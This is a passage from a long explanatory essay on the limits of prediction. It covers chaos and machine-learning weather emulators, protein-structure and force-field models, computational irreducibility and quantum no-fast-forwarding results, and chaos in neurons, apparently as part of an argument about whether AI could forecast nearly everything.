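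The analysis still has errors, so forecasters run the model many times from slightly different starting states, producing a set of forecasts called an ensemble. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), whose forecasts are the usual standard of comparison, repeats the assimilation with small changes to the observations and the model to get 50 plausible estimates of the current state of the atmosphere. It then adds disturbances of the kind that grow fastest. If it rains over Madrid in 13 of 51 runs, the chance of rain is about 25%.

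### A day per decade

To judge how far ahead a forecast is useful, meteorologists often compare the predicted departures from the seasonal average with the actual departures. The correlation between them is 1 for a perfect forecast and about 0 for a worthless one. By convention, a forecast is useful until the correlation falls below 0.6. Rasp and colleagues, citing a 2015 review, note that forecasts have traditionally gained about one day of lead time per decade. A six-day forecast is therefore about as good now as a five-day forecast was ten years ago.

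Computing power grew far faster. ECMWF made its first operational forecasts in 1979 on a Cray-1 with a peak speed of 160 million operations per second. The machines it installed about four decades later are more than a hundred million times as fast, or about 27 doublings. The number of observations also grew, from about 0.75 million a day for 1979 to about 24 million for 2018 in ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. That is five doublings.

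The useful range grew by about four days over those four decades, so each extra day came with a hundredfold increase in computing power and more than twice as many observations. Scientists also improved their models and assimilation methods, so more computing power alone would presumably have extended the range less.

The horizon formula explains why the range of forecasts has grown slowly. Errors in operational forecasts double about every 1 to 1.5 days, according to *Exploring the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with Machine Learning Models* (Hakim, Vonich and Snyder, 2025). To predict one day further ahead, forecasters must therefore cut the starting error by a third to a half.

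The middle reading requires a definite forecast of the weather on a day next year. Good forecasts now reach about ten days ahead. At a gain of one day per decade, extending them to a full year would take about 3,500 years, even if the atmosphere set no limit on how far ahead it could be predicted.

### Learned emulators

In the past few years forecasters have found that they can avoid most of the computing by using a learned emulator. This is a neural network that predicts the next state of the weather from patterns in past weather, without solving the equations of fluid motion. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, takes in two states of the atmosphere six hours apart and predicts the state six hours after the second. It then uses that prediction as input for the next one, and repeats this until it reaches the forecast date.

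GraphCast's encoder moves the data from a latitude-longitude grid onto a mesh of triangles around the globe. Sixteen layers pass information between points on the mesh, and a decoder converts the result back to the grid. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the squared error between its predictions and the archive. The smallest version has 36.7 million parameters and was trained on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015.

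A network trained to minimise squared error tends to blur its forecasts. If a storm might strike either of two towns, predicting a weak storm over both gives the lowest expected error. GenCast, a model from 2024, avoids much of this blurring by refining random noise into one plausible state of the atmosphere twelve hours ahead. Different noise gives a different forecast, so repeated runs form an ensemble.

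WeatherNext 3, Google's model of September 2026, also uses random noise to produce its 64 forecasts, but its training minimises a different score, the continuous ranked probability score:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|

Here y is what happened, X and X′ are two independent forecasts from the ensemble, and E denotes an average. Lower scores are better. The first term is the average error. The second lowers the score when the forecasts are more spread out, so the network can't do well by repeating a single cautious guess.

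Emulators take very little computing power to run. *AI 기상예측 모델, 슈퍼컴퓨터 예보를 넘어섰나* (Lee, 2026), a Korean review of the evidence, reports that GraphCast makes a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip, and GenCast a fifteen-day forecast in eight minutes. AIGFS, which the American weather agency NOAA introduced in December 2025, uses 0.3% of the computing power of the agency's physics-based model. That reduction equals about eight doublings of compute, slightly more than the increase that accompanied each extra day of forecast range in the past, but this saving can be made only once.

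Machine-learning forecasts are also more accurate than physics-based ones on most measures. According to Lee, GraphCast beat ECMWF's main physics-based forecast on more than 90% of 1,380 measures, and GenCast beat ECMWF's ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320. Google's researchers ran both comparisons, but ECMWF reports similar results from its own emulator, AIFS, which it has run since February 2025, and from an ensemble version it has run since July 2025. It says both outperform its physics-based forecasts for most quantities, in the upper air and at the surface.

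Rasp and colleagues compared WeatherNext 3 with the AIFS ensemble over six weeks in July and August 2026 and found that its scores were about 10% better in the upper air during the first week of the forecast. Its scores were about 5% better than those of Google's previous model, a gain they equate to six more hours of lead time. The previous model was little more than a year old, whereas at a rate of one day per decade, gaining six hours of lead time would have taken two and a half years.

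The largest gains were at short range. For temperatures at weather stations that were not in its training data, WeatherNext 3 scored up to 40% better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. This gain comes partly from the model's finer detail and from training on station readings, which improve tomorrow's forecast but do little for next month's. For tropical cyclones, Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) says the company's forecasts can give an extra day of warning.

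Emulators do worse on the most dangerous days. Lee cites a 2026 study in which ECMWF's physics-based model consistently beat GraphCast and two Chinese emulators, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, at predicting record-breaking heat, cold and wind. Emulators learn from an archive of past weather, so they have no examples of new records to learn from, while the equations of motion apply to all weather. The tests of WeatherNext 3 stop at 4 millimetres of rain in six hours, so they don't settle whether newer emulators have closed this gap for rain.

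Most emulators also still depend on a physics-based model for their starting state. When ECMWF upgraded its physics-based system, the new soil moisture values caused AIFS to produce blobs of rain far from any weather system. The network had learned a false link between wet soil and rain, according to an ECMWF presentation (2026). ECMWF nicknamed the fault "rain pox" and retrained the model. After a later upgrade, ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* reported that the new version's scores fell most in the Arctic. WeatherNext 3 reduces the dependence by using satellite images directly, which lets it issue a new forecast every hour, but it still needs an analysis.

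None of this has extended day-to-day forecasts much past two weeks. Dong and Mengaldo (2026), in *S2S-JEPA*, write that AI models do very well up to that point and then deteriorate, largely because they are trained to reproduce fine details that nobody can predict. *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) says that information about the atmosphere's starting state fades within two to three weeks. The remaining skill comes mostly from conditions that change slowly, such as sea temperature. From these, a farmer can learn that next month will probably be wetter than usual, but not which days will be wet.

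### Estimates of the limit

The two-week figure predates Lorenz's 1969 argument that some errors spread from small eddies to larger scales too fast for better data to help. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) traces the figure to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere.

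Later estimates, made with better models, are similar. In 2019 Fuqing Zhang and colleagues found that cutting starting errors to a tenth of today's size would extend skilful forecasts in the middle latitudes to about 15 days. Other researchers ran pairs of nearly identical simulations, fine enough to represent large thunderstorms, and found that the differences between them stopped growing after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Averaging an ensemble of forecasts removes some of the random error, and Vonich and Hakim cite an estimate of about 23 days for such averages.

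*Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) describes how a tiny error spreads. It grows first where air is rising and rain is forming, and within 6 to 12 hours the clouds in two nearly identical simulations no longer match. Waves and the air flowing out of the cloud tops then carry the differences farther away. Finally, the differences reach the large weather systems, where they double about once a day. Errors in today's forecasts start at this last stage because they are already large when the forecast begins.

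The first stages of error growth begin to matter once starting errors fall to about a tenth of their present size. Until then, each halving of the error adds roughly a day to the forecast range, and after that each halving adds less than the one before. Selz and Craig found that the range levelled off at 12 to 13 days in the physics-based model ICON, run at a grid spacing of 20 km. They measured the range as the time until the spread between runs reached a quarter of its maximum, so a higher threshold would give a longer range.

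These estimates suggest that forecasts could extend perhaps five days further ahead. If forecasters keep gaining a day per decade, they will cut the starting error tenfold in 33 to 50 years, and emulators may shorten that considerably. But after about a tenfold cut, further reductions in the error start to add less to the forecast range.

### Skill at 33 days

Vonich and Hakim dispute the limit itself. They took GraphCast forecasts from 732 start times, two for every day of 2020, and asked whether a slightly different starting state would have given a much better forecast each time. They searched for such a state in hindsight, using the weather that followed.

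They ran a forecast, compared it with ERA5 at every six-hour step, and calculated how a small change in each starting number would have altered the total error. This is practical with a neural network because standard training software calculates these effects automatically. They then adjusted all the starting numbers slightly to reduce the error and repeated the process, usually dozens of times. They first fitted two days of weather, then lengthened the window three days at a time, because fitting a long forecast all at once tends to get stuck.

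With a final window of 14 days, the tuned starting states cut the squared error at ten days by 86% on average, which makes the typical error a little over 60% smaller. The reduction in squared error ranged from 77% to 91% across cases. For 61 of the start times, Vonich and Hakim used more precise arithmetic and extended the window to 32 days, the longest that would fit in the chip's memory. In those runs, the forecast pattern of air pressure in the middle of the atmosphere stayed above the 0.6 threshold for 27.5 days, and skill was statistically detectable for 33 days.

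Some of the evidence suggests that the tuning corrected real errors in ERA5. The changes were no larger than the usual errors in an analysis. On average, they strengthened the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Weather balloon data independently suggest that ERA5 makes part of that circulation too weak. The tuned forecasts were mostly not much smoother than ERA5, so blurring doesn't explain the gain. Results were similar in twelve cases that used an American reconstruction instead of ERA5.

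But most of the benefit didn't carry over to another model. When Vonich and Hakim gave the 732 tuned states to Pangu-Weather, some forecasts got worse, and the squared error fell by at most 21%. That was on day four, when GraphCast's error had fallen by 62%. The comparison slightly disadvantages Pangu-Weather, which uses only one of the two starting times and doesn't use vertical air speed. Even so, they conclude that the tuning corrected faults in GraphCast as well as in the starting data.

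### Does the result describe the atmosphere or the model?

Vonich and Hakim argue that if small errors destroyed all large-scale predictability within two weeks, no starting state could give a skilful forecast of the real weather after that. Since such states exist, they think the atmosphere itself must be predictable for at least that long at large scales. They also think small eddies may affect large weather systems less than Lorenz supposed. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) offers a compatible theory in which the two-week limit applies to the full state of the atmosphere but not to its slower patterns, though it notes that only GraphCast has shown the effect.

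A good starting state chosen with hindsight is weaker evidence of predictability than it looks. Suppose that on day ten a thunderstorm nobody could have foreseen pushes the jet stream slightly north. Because the tuning process uses the observed weather, it can make a tiny change to the day-zero state that GraphCast's own chaotic dynamics will amplify into the same northward shift by day ten. The forecast then matches the weather, even though nothing in the atmosphere on day zero indicated that the storm would form.

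Mathematicians use the word "shadow" for a computed path that stays close to another path, and Hakim and colleagues suggest that the tuned forecasts are shadows of the real weather. Shadows can last far longer than forecasts stay accurate. Hakim and colleagues cite a shadow in Lorenz's three-equation model of 1963 that lasts 850,000 units of the model's time. According to the horizon formula, a rounding error in the sixteenth digit ruins a forecast of the same model after about 40 units.

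Finding the right starting state in advance would also take extreme precision. The difference between two nearly identical GraphCast forecasts doubles about once a day, so for an error to stay harmless for 32 days, it must start about four billion times smaller than the size at which it would do harm. Vonich and Hakim used ordinary 32-bit numbers, which record a temperature to within a few hundred-thousandths of a degree, and found them too coarse for windows much longer than 14 days.

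GraphCast's behaviour on longer timescales would matter less if tiny errors grew in emulators as they do in the atmosphere. Selz and Craig tested this with six emulators (Pangu-Weather, GraphCast, GenCast, Aurora, FourCastNet and NeuralGCM). They ran five forecasts with each model for 26 June 2021, a day with strong storms over North America, and reduced the differences between the starting states to 0.1% of their normal size. In ICON with a 2.5 km grid, the energy of the differences grew about 100,000-fold in twelve hours, mostly where it was raining.

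No emulator reproduced this in a physically consistent way. Pangu-Weather and Aurora showed no burst of error growth. Taken at face value, their results would mean that better data could extend forecasts indefinitely. The other four showed faster growth, but it was spread evenly over the map instead of following the rain. Selz and Craig traced this growth to numerical noise from graphics chips. In FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, it disappeared when they ran the same programs on ordinary processors.

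Selz and Craig attribute the failure to the training archive, whose analyses differ from the true atmosphere by about a thousand times as much as the test disturbances. The networks therefore had no chance to learn what such a small disturbance does. The experiment covers a single start date and uses another model, ICON, as its standard of truth. But ICON calculates how storms develop, and Selz and Craig trust it more than the networks on this question. They see no sign that the failure harms everyday forecasts, whose starting errors are far too large for it to matter.

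Emulators may forecast so well partly because they miss this growth in errors. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained networks on a simple system of equations with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, for which they knew the true behaviour exactly. A network trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, underestimated the growth rate of errors about eightfold, but it predicted those variables much better than a network trained on the full data. The researchers think it had learned the average effect of the fast variables without the errors that those variables introduce into the slow ones.

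Pangu-Weather, which comes as four separate networks with different time steps, shows a similar pattern. The 24-hour network gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days and shows no rapid growth of tiny errors. In the 1-hour network, tiny errors grow more as they do in ICON, but its forecasts are useful for only 2 days. Part of that drop may be because the 1-hour network has to reuse its output 24 times as often. The experiment with known equations is stronger evidence, because it shows directly that a network can forecast a system well while making it look far more predictable than it is. GraphCast's 33 days could overstate the weather's predictability in the same way.

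Vonich and Hakim have since become less sure themselves. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (November 2026), they tuned GraphCast instead of the starting states, separately for each of 36 start times. Changing about 90,000 parameters, 0.25% of the model's total, reduced the ten-day error by 86%, about as much as tuning the starting state did. A close fit therefore can't show whether the original error was in the data or in the model.

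They then tuned both together but accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. Under this rule, the new starting states alone reduced GraphCast's average error over ten days by 31%, compared with 79% without the rule. Pangu-Weather's error reduction rose from 14% to 21%. The improvement that both models share is the part most likely to come from real corrections to the starting data, though both models learned from the same archive and may share some of its mistakes.

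When Vonich and Hakim adjusted GraphCast separately for each day of the forecast, the fit improved further, but overfitting would also produce this improvement. They now write that this "raises uncertainty" about whether their 30-day result reflects a longer limit on the atmosphere's predictability.

### A test in real time

To settle the matter, a forecaster would have to find the better starting states without knowing the future. They could take the state of the atmosphere two weeks ago, tune it to fit everything observed since, run the model past today and publish the forecast. After a year or more of such forecasts, anyone could check them against instruments whose data was not used in the tuning and compare them with ECMWF's ensemble. Useful daily forecasts at 25 days would show that the two-week limit is wrong. Failure would be harder to interpret, since the method might have failed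 to find starting states that would have worked.

The 2020 experiment already allows a rough version of this test, and the result is discouraging. The forecasts with a 14-day window were tuned using weather only through day 14, so they were true predictions only after that. By day 14, their errors were about as large as those of an ordinary forecast after five days. The errors then grew at the ordinary rate and reached those of the untuned forecasts near day 30. In the runs with a 32-day window, detectable skill ended on day 33, one day after the tuning did. The long range seems to come mainly from the weather used in the tuning.

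A second test would give the tuned states to a physics-based model that represents thunderstorms. If the simulated large weather systems stayed accurate for a month while the storms inside them diverged from the real ones, Vonich and Hakim's view of the atmosphere would be much better supported. A grid spacing of a few kilometres required too much computing for Selz and Craig to include their 2.5 km version of ICON when they measured the limit. The ICON run at 1.25 km on JUPITER shows that month-long simulations at this level of detail are now possible, at least on the largest machines.

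Even full success in both tests would fall well short of the middle reading. The GraphCast version in these experiments has a grid spacing of about 110 km at the equator and doesn't represent anything as small as a thunderstorm. It might predict a month ahead that a low-pressure system will cross Spain, but not whether the rain will fall on Madrid or the mountains to the north.

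## Predicting without simulating every part

AI weather models now beat physics-based ones on most measures with a small fraction of the computing. They suggest the best reply to the objection that direct simulation takes too much computing, which is that nobody needs to follow every molecule if a rule that takes less computing gives the same answer. Simulating the atmosphere on a millimetre grid is about 80 doublings of computing power away, but that hardly matters if forecasters can do without one. The strength of this reply depends on how many systems have such a rule and what it takes to find it.

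### Averages in place of molecules

The best-known rules of this kind describe gases. Take a molecule of mass m moving at speed v towards the wall of a sealed room. When it bounces back, it gives the wall a push of 2mv. If the room has length L, the molecule returns after a time 2L/v, so its average force on the wall is mv²/L. Adding up the forces from all N molecules and dividing by the area of the wall gives the pressure

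p = N × (average of mv²) / V

where V is the volume of the room. The average of mv² equals kT, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, so p = NkT/V. Real molecules collide long before they cross the room, but collisions only pass motion from one molecule to another and leave the average unchanged.

If a heater warms the room from 20°C to 30°C, the formula gives a pressure rise of 3.4%, from 101.3 to 104.8 kilopascals. One multiplication replaces a simulation of 10^27 molecules. Chance hardly affects the result, because about 3 × 10^23 molecules hit each square centimetre of wall every second. Even over a thousandth of a second, random variation in the number of hits changes the pressure by less than one part in ten billion.

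A coarse description works when the details it leaves out don't affect what the averages do next. Let x be the full state of a system, f the rule that moves it forward, P the averaging and F the coarse rule. The condition is then

P(f(x)) = F(P(x))

In words, simulating the details and then averaging must give the same result as averaging first and then applying the coarse rule. A gas in a box meets this condition almost exactly, but a cell in a weather model meets it only roughly, because two cells with the same average humidity can contain different clouds and produce different amounts of rain. Even a perfect coarse rule predicts only the averages it uses, so nobody can work out from a gas's pressure where a particular speck of dust will land.

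### Protein structures

Physicists derived the gas rule from theory. For more complicated systems, a neural network can sometimes learn a rule from examples. Outside weather forecasting, this has worked best for predicting the structure of proteins.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. Finding the shape by experiment usually means growing a crystal of the protein and measuring how it scatters X-rays, which is expensive, as Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* explains. The biochemist Christian Anfinsen showed that, under the right conditions, a protein's amino acid sequence determines its shape. A computer could therefore find the shape by simulating the folding, but this takes far too long for many proteins. At 100 microseconds of simulated time a day, roughly the speed of Anton's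 latest successor, simulating a protein that folds in one second would take about 27 years.

AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind announced in 2020, predicts a protein's shape without simulating how it folds. It compares the protein's sequence with similar sequences from other organisms. If a change at one position tends to come with a change at another, the two positions probably touch in the folded protein. The network learned to turn such clues into a shape by training on structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that now holds more than 200,000 structures found by experiment. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that the network does not derive the shape from a theory of folding.

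The CASP competition tests these programs every two years on unpublished structures. The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale* puts AlphaFold 2's accuracy at almost 90%, compared with at most 60% for earlier systems. Researchers have since moved on to harder problems, such as predicting how several proteins fit together. Mao and Yang (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories at the 2026 competition. The team's program runs several prediction engines side by side and picks the best of their structures.

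Accuracy drops on proteins unlike those in the archive. Some proteins switch between two shapes, and *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (2026) reports that AlphaFold succeeded on only one of seven such proteins outside its training data. It also predicted shapes that contradicted strong evidence from related sequences, which suggests it was reproducing memorised structures. *Pearl* (2025) found a similar fault in models that predict where a drug molecule attaches to a protein. These models sometimes put the molecule in a pocket that is common in the training data when it belongs elsewhere.

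A forecaster can't rely on the programs to warn of such failures. George Makhatadze, a biologist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, found that every tool he tested overestimated its own accuracy, according to Technology Networks' *Blind Spots Revealed in AI Tools for Protein Structure Prediction*. AlphaFold 2 and a similar program gave physically implausible structures for altered sequences. Makhatadze recommends checking predictions with molecular dynamics simulations.

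More data of the right kind can make predictions much more accurate. Five drug companies trained OpenFold3, an open counterpart to AlphaFold's latest version, on 20,167 of their private structures of proteins with drug-like and other molecules attached. Inc. Russia reported in September 2026 that the model then predicted more than half of 1,056 test structures with high accuracy, up from about a third. One participant estimated that the public archive may have only about 10,000 such structures.

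### Learned forces

Chemists use a different shortcut to simulate how atoms move. They replace density functional theory, the usual quantum method for calculating forces, with a learned model. The model estimates each atom's energy from the positions of its near neighbours, then calculates the forces from how the total energy changes as atoms move. Because each atom's energy depends only on its neighbours, doubling the number of atoms doubles the work, whereas with density functional theory it multiplies the work by eight. In 2020 a team used such a model on the American supercomputer Summit to simulate more than a nanosecond of motion per day for 100 million atoms.

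The training data comes from the quantum method. Open Molecules 2025, a dataset from Meta and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, contains more than 100 million quantum calculations on systems of up to 350 atoms. Producing it took about six billion processor-hours, but models trained on such data can run roughly 10,000 times faster than the quantum method. For small organic molecules, the best models predict energies within about one kilocalorie per mole of the quantum method's, which is close enough for most chemistry.

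These models also do worse on unfamiliar cases. Researchers in Berkeley tested three that had been trained mainly on crystals whose atoms were near their resting positions. All three underestimated the forces on atoms far from rest, for example at surfaces and defects. Because the errors were consistent, a little extra training data corrected much of the problem. Other faults are harder to fix. A model that includes only interactions between nearby atoms leaves out the forces from distant electric charges, and one trained on density functional theory also learns that method's errors.

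Learned force models also save less computation than they seem to. AlphaFold predicts a protein's structure without simulating how it folds, but a simulation that uses learned forces still has to run the same number of steps. Although each step takes less computation, a molecular forecast would still arrive far too late.

### Systems that may have no shortcut

The physicist Stephen Wolfram argues that many systems can't be predicted by any shortcut. His evidence comes from cellular automata, which are rows or grids of cells that change by a fixed rule. In the simplest kind, each cell in a row is black or white, and its next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colourings, and a rule sets the next colour for each, so there are 2^8, or 256, possible rules.

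Some of these rules produce patterns that look random. Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if no method predicts it much faster than running it. To learn its state after a million steps, a forecaster must run a million steps or do equivalent work. Wolfram concluded from experiments that most of the complicated automata are irreducible, and he thinks such systems are common in nature.

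In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld asked whether these automata have predictable coarse versions. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, gave each block a single colour, and looked for a coarse rule that met the condition P(f(x)) = F(P(x)) exactly. They found one for 240 of the 256 rules.

Rule 146, a cellular automaton, shows how this works. A cell turns black if it and both its neighbours are black, or if only one of the three is black and that one is a neighbour. The resulting pattern looks random. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided the row into blocks of three cells and called a block black only if all three were black. Three steps of rule 146 then always match one step of rule 128, under which a block stays black only if both its neighbours are also black. A black stretch therefore loses one block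 at each end per step of rule 128, so we can calculate without running the automaton that a stretch of 100 black blocks will disappear after 50 of these steps, or 150 steps of rule 146.

But the coarse version is predictable largely because it keeps so little of the original pattern. In a random row of a million blocks, the longest black stretch is usually only six or seven blocks, so the coarse picture turns completely white after about four steps. The original pattern keeps changing, but the coarse rule gives no information about those changes. Rule 184, a simple model of cars on a one-lane road, has a more useful coarse version, which preserves the density of cars and shows where jams form and dissolve.

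Rule 110 is the hardest test, because it can carry out any computation that a computer can. *Prediction* (2010) overstates the result when it describes Rule 110 as becoming relatively simple and predictable in a coarse version. Israeli and Goldenfeld found some coarse versions that discard very little, and others, which they call trivial, that only record that certain patterns never reappear. They suspect that nearly all automata have coarse versions if the blocks are large enough, and that with more computing power they would have found them for the remaining 16 rules. Their evidence for this is mostly numerical.

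So a system's large-scale behaviour can be predictable even when its details are irreducible, but a coarse rule may not cover the quantity someone wants to predict. The middle reading requires predictions for any large-scale quantity, including those with no coarse rule.

### The no-fast-forwarding theorem

Physicists have proved a limit similar to irreducibility for quantum systems. A quantum system changes according to its Hamiltonian, H, a table of numbers that describes its energies and interactions. Fast-forwarding means calculating its state after a time t with far less computing than following it for that time would take. Berry, Ahokas and colleagues (2007), in *Efficient quantum algorithms for simulating sparse Hamiltonians*, proved that no general method can do this. (This is Dominic Berry, not the Michael Berry who studied billiard balls.) For some systems, even a quantum computer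 must look up entries in H at least

‖H‖t / 2π

times, where ‖H‖ is the largest energy in the system, in units where ħ is 1. The minimum doubles when the time doubles.

To prove that no general shortcut exists, Berry and colleagues designed a system in which a particle travels along one of two parallel tracks. A string of N bits determines where the tracks cross, so the particle changes sides at every 1. It finishes on its original side if the number of 1s is even and on the other side if it is odd. Even a quantum computer needs N/2 look-ups to tell which, and a general shortcut would get the answer with fewer, which is impossible.

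Some systems can still have shortcuts. For example, one multiplication gives the position of a steadily turning clock hand after a billion turns. In *Fast-forwarding of Hamiltonians and Exponentially Precise Measurements*, Atia and Aharonov (2016) showed that such shortcuts, called fast-forwarding, exist for systems whose local interactions have the same effect in any order, and for electrons that don't interact with each other. They also constructed an example from Shor's algorithm, a quantum method for factoring numbers. *Quantum Differential Equation Solvers with Low State Preparation Cost* (2025) extends fast-forwarding to systems that lose energy, for example through friction. The effects of their early history fade, so a program can skip most of it.

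Such exceptions are rare among systems of *n* qubits in which only nearby qubits interact. Lee, Pilatowsky-Cameo and Choi (2026) proved in *Sustained growth of quantum circuit complexity in many-body Hamiltonian dynamics* that choosing the interaction strengths at random has zero probability of producing a system that allows fast-forwarding to arbitrarily late times. But their proof concerns times that grow exponentially with *n* and doesn't show how quickly the required computing grows before then, so it doesn't rule out a shortcut for predicting earlier times, such as next week.

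Lee and colleagues also explain why coarse descriptions still work. After a hot system reaches thermal equilibrium, its complete state keeps getting harder to reproduce, but any sufficiently small part remains fairly easy to reproduce. Someone who looks only at small parts therefore needs little more than the temperature to describe them.

### Proved limits, conjectures and better algorithms

Berry and colleagues' theorem treats H as a black box that a program can only consult one entry at a time, so a program that knows how a system is built may do better. *On the Impossibility of General Parallel Fast-forwarding of Hamiltonian Simulation* (Chia, Chung and colleagues, 2023) proves, also for black boxes, that running many processors at once doesn't help in general. Its version of the result for ordinary local interactions relies on an unproved assumption from cryptography.

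Atia and Aharonov's argument against a general method covers all physically realistic systems, but it rests on a conjecture. Such a method would let quantum computers quickly solve every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes (BQP would equal PSPACE). Nearly all experts think the two are different, but nobody has proved it. The belief that ordinary computers can't efficiently simulate every quantum system is also a conjecture. If it were wrong, physicists would no longer need a list of numbers that doubles in length with each added particle, which would help far more than any increase in computing power could.

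Whether or not these conjectures are true, every algorithm has two limits. If an answer depends on every molecule in a room, the algorithm has to read data about every molecule. It also can't recover information missing from the starting data, so a more efficient algorithm doesn't remove the limits that chaos puts on prediction.

Ordinary improvements in algorithms are much smaller than these gaps in computing power. NOAA's weather emulator saves about eight doublings of compute and learned force models save about 13, but a millimetre grid needs 80 or so. Algorithms discovered by AI have so far fallen well short too. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method people had used since 1969. When applied repeatedly to matrices with 16,384 rows, the new method saves about 13% of the multiplications.

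A December 2026 experiment, *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng 2026), tested whether AI can write new shortcuts for itself. Twelve AI coding agents had to predict protein structures within a fixed time and without using other neural networks. The score, out of 100, is the average share of amino acids placed within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. The agents' shortcuts depended on the same databases of known sequences and structures that AlphaFold learned from. The best agent, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 56.9 with access to them but only 24.1 without. On proteins with no similar structure in the databases, the agents scored less than half as high as AlphaFold 3. Physics-based scoring, which Makhatadze recommends as a check, was barely better than chance at picking the better of two attempts.

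### Branwen's argument about complexity

Complexity theory studies how quickly the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size. The writer Ramez Naam used it to argue against a sudden intelligence explosion. He said that many real problems, such as protein folding, become exponentially harder as they grow, so extra computing power would bring smaller and smaller gains.

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern Branwen replies that such results usually concern exact solutions to the worst possible cases. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities, known as the travelling salesman problem, is a standard example of a hard problem, yet by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible length. A machine can also use better hardware or change the problem, as engineers do when they paint lines on a warehouse floor for robots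 to follow.

Branwen adds that small advantages can have large effects. By his estimate, a chess program that would score 94% of the points against the world's best player would win 99.8% of five-game matches. He concludes that complexity theory shows at most that neither people nor AIs are omnipotent.

This is a good answer to Naam, and AlphaFold supports it. Evolved proteins mostly fold reliably, so they are far from the worst cases. But Branwen's argument, like the replies to Heninger and Johnson about chaos, concerns what a machine can achieve, and it gives little support to near-omniscient prediction. A machine pursuing a goal can settle for a slightly longer route or avoid a hard problem, while a near-omniscient predictor has to answer whatever question it is asked.

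### Is special-purpose software enough?

Wentworth wrote that software would approach omniscience even if people used only "special-purpose reasoning algorithms". This is plausible with unlimited computing power, because a single program that simulates every particle using the laws of physics would cover every subject. The programs people can actually run are shortcuts, and each covers a narrow range of subjects. AlphaFold, for example, can predict the shape of a protein but can't forecast rain.

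Wentworth's premise holds best where computing can produce the training data. Chemists can calculate as many examples as they can pay for, so cheaper computing leads directly to better force models. Protein structures, however, have to come from laboratories, and the Protein Data Bank's managers estimate that replacing the archive would cost about $20 billion, or $100,000 per structure. Weather models needed decades of observations from around the world. For something that has happened only a few times, such as the eruption of a particular volcano, there are too few cases to build a large archive, however much anyone spends.

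General-purpose AI may reduce the design work that each new subject needs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that its latest models match or beat specialised ones on most of the protein tasks it tested, but are still clearly weak at predicting complete structures. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's Claude designed proteins that attached to 14 of 15 targets. Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, notes that Claude did this by running existing specialist models, guided by a very long prompt on how to use them.

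General models may need subject-specific data too. Tu (2026), in *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, found that the newest Claude models can predict the next amino acid in obscure bacterial proteins, and attributes this to training on large numbers of sequences. The models could also do this for 56 proteins made public only in August 2026, so they had learned more than a list of known sequences. GPT-6.2 showed no sign of such training, which suggests that a general model can become quite capable at protein design without it. Ouyang, in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, argues that general models predict protein structures mostly from memory.

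Special-purpose software is therefore enough for subjects with stable rules and plenty of examples, as long as new cases resemble old ones. Near-omniscient prediction would require the same success in almost every subject. Someone would have to keep finding subjects that lack a model, gathering data and checking where each model fails. Researchers do this work today, and a machine that could do it for every subject would be close to AGI.

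## Predicting people and world events

Human affairs, unlike the weather, have no agreed equations. Much of the starting state a forecast would need is also inside people's heads. Someone can plan for months to resign or start a war without leaving any trace a sensor could detect.

The middle reading still covers human affairs, so a near-omniscient predictor would have to know how a particular woman in Madrid will vote next year, who will win the election and what the winner will do about rents. Under the weak reading, it would need only the best odds that obtainable data allow, and for most human events nobody knows how good those odds could be.

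### Chaos in the brain

AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reviews experiments on whether neurons behave chaotically, and single neurons can. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's four-variable equations, derived from experiments on the squid's giant nerve fibre, can produce steady, regular or chaotic behaviour. One neuron in the spiny lobster works so close to the border between regular and chaotic firing that it can switch between them.

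Small networks can be chaotic too. In connected neurons from a guinea pig, uncertainty about the network's state doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds. By the horizon formula, measuring those neurons a thousand times more accurately would extend a forecast by at most a tenth of a second.

Brains also seem able to turn chaos on and off. In the part of a rabbit's brain that processes smells, firing is normally chaotic, but it becomes regular when the rabbit smells something it has learned to recognise. The retina's response goes from regular to chaotic as a light flashes faster. Below nine flashes a second, each flash produces the same response. Above nine, only every second response matches, above twelve only every fourth, and above fifteen the response is chaotic.

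The evidence is much weaker for whole brains. Each scalp electrode records millions of neurons at once, and researchers disagree about whether normal recordings show chaos or only noise. Recordings of epileptic seizures are clearly chaotic, with errors doubling every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds.

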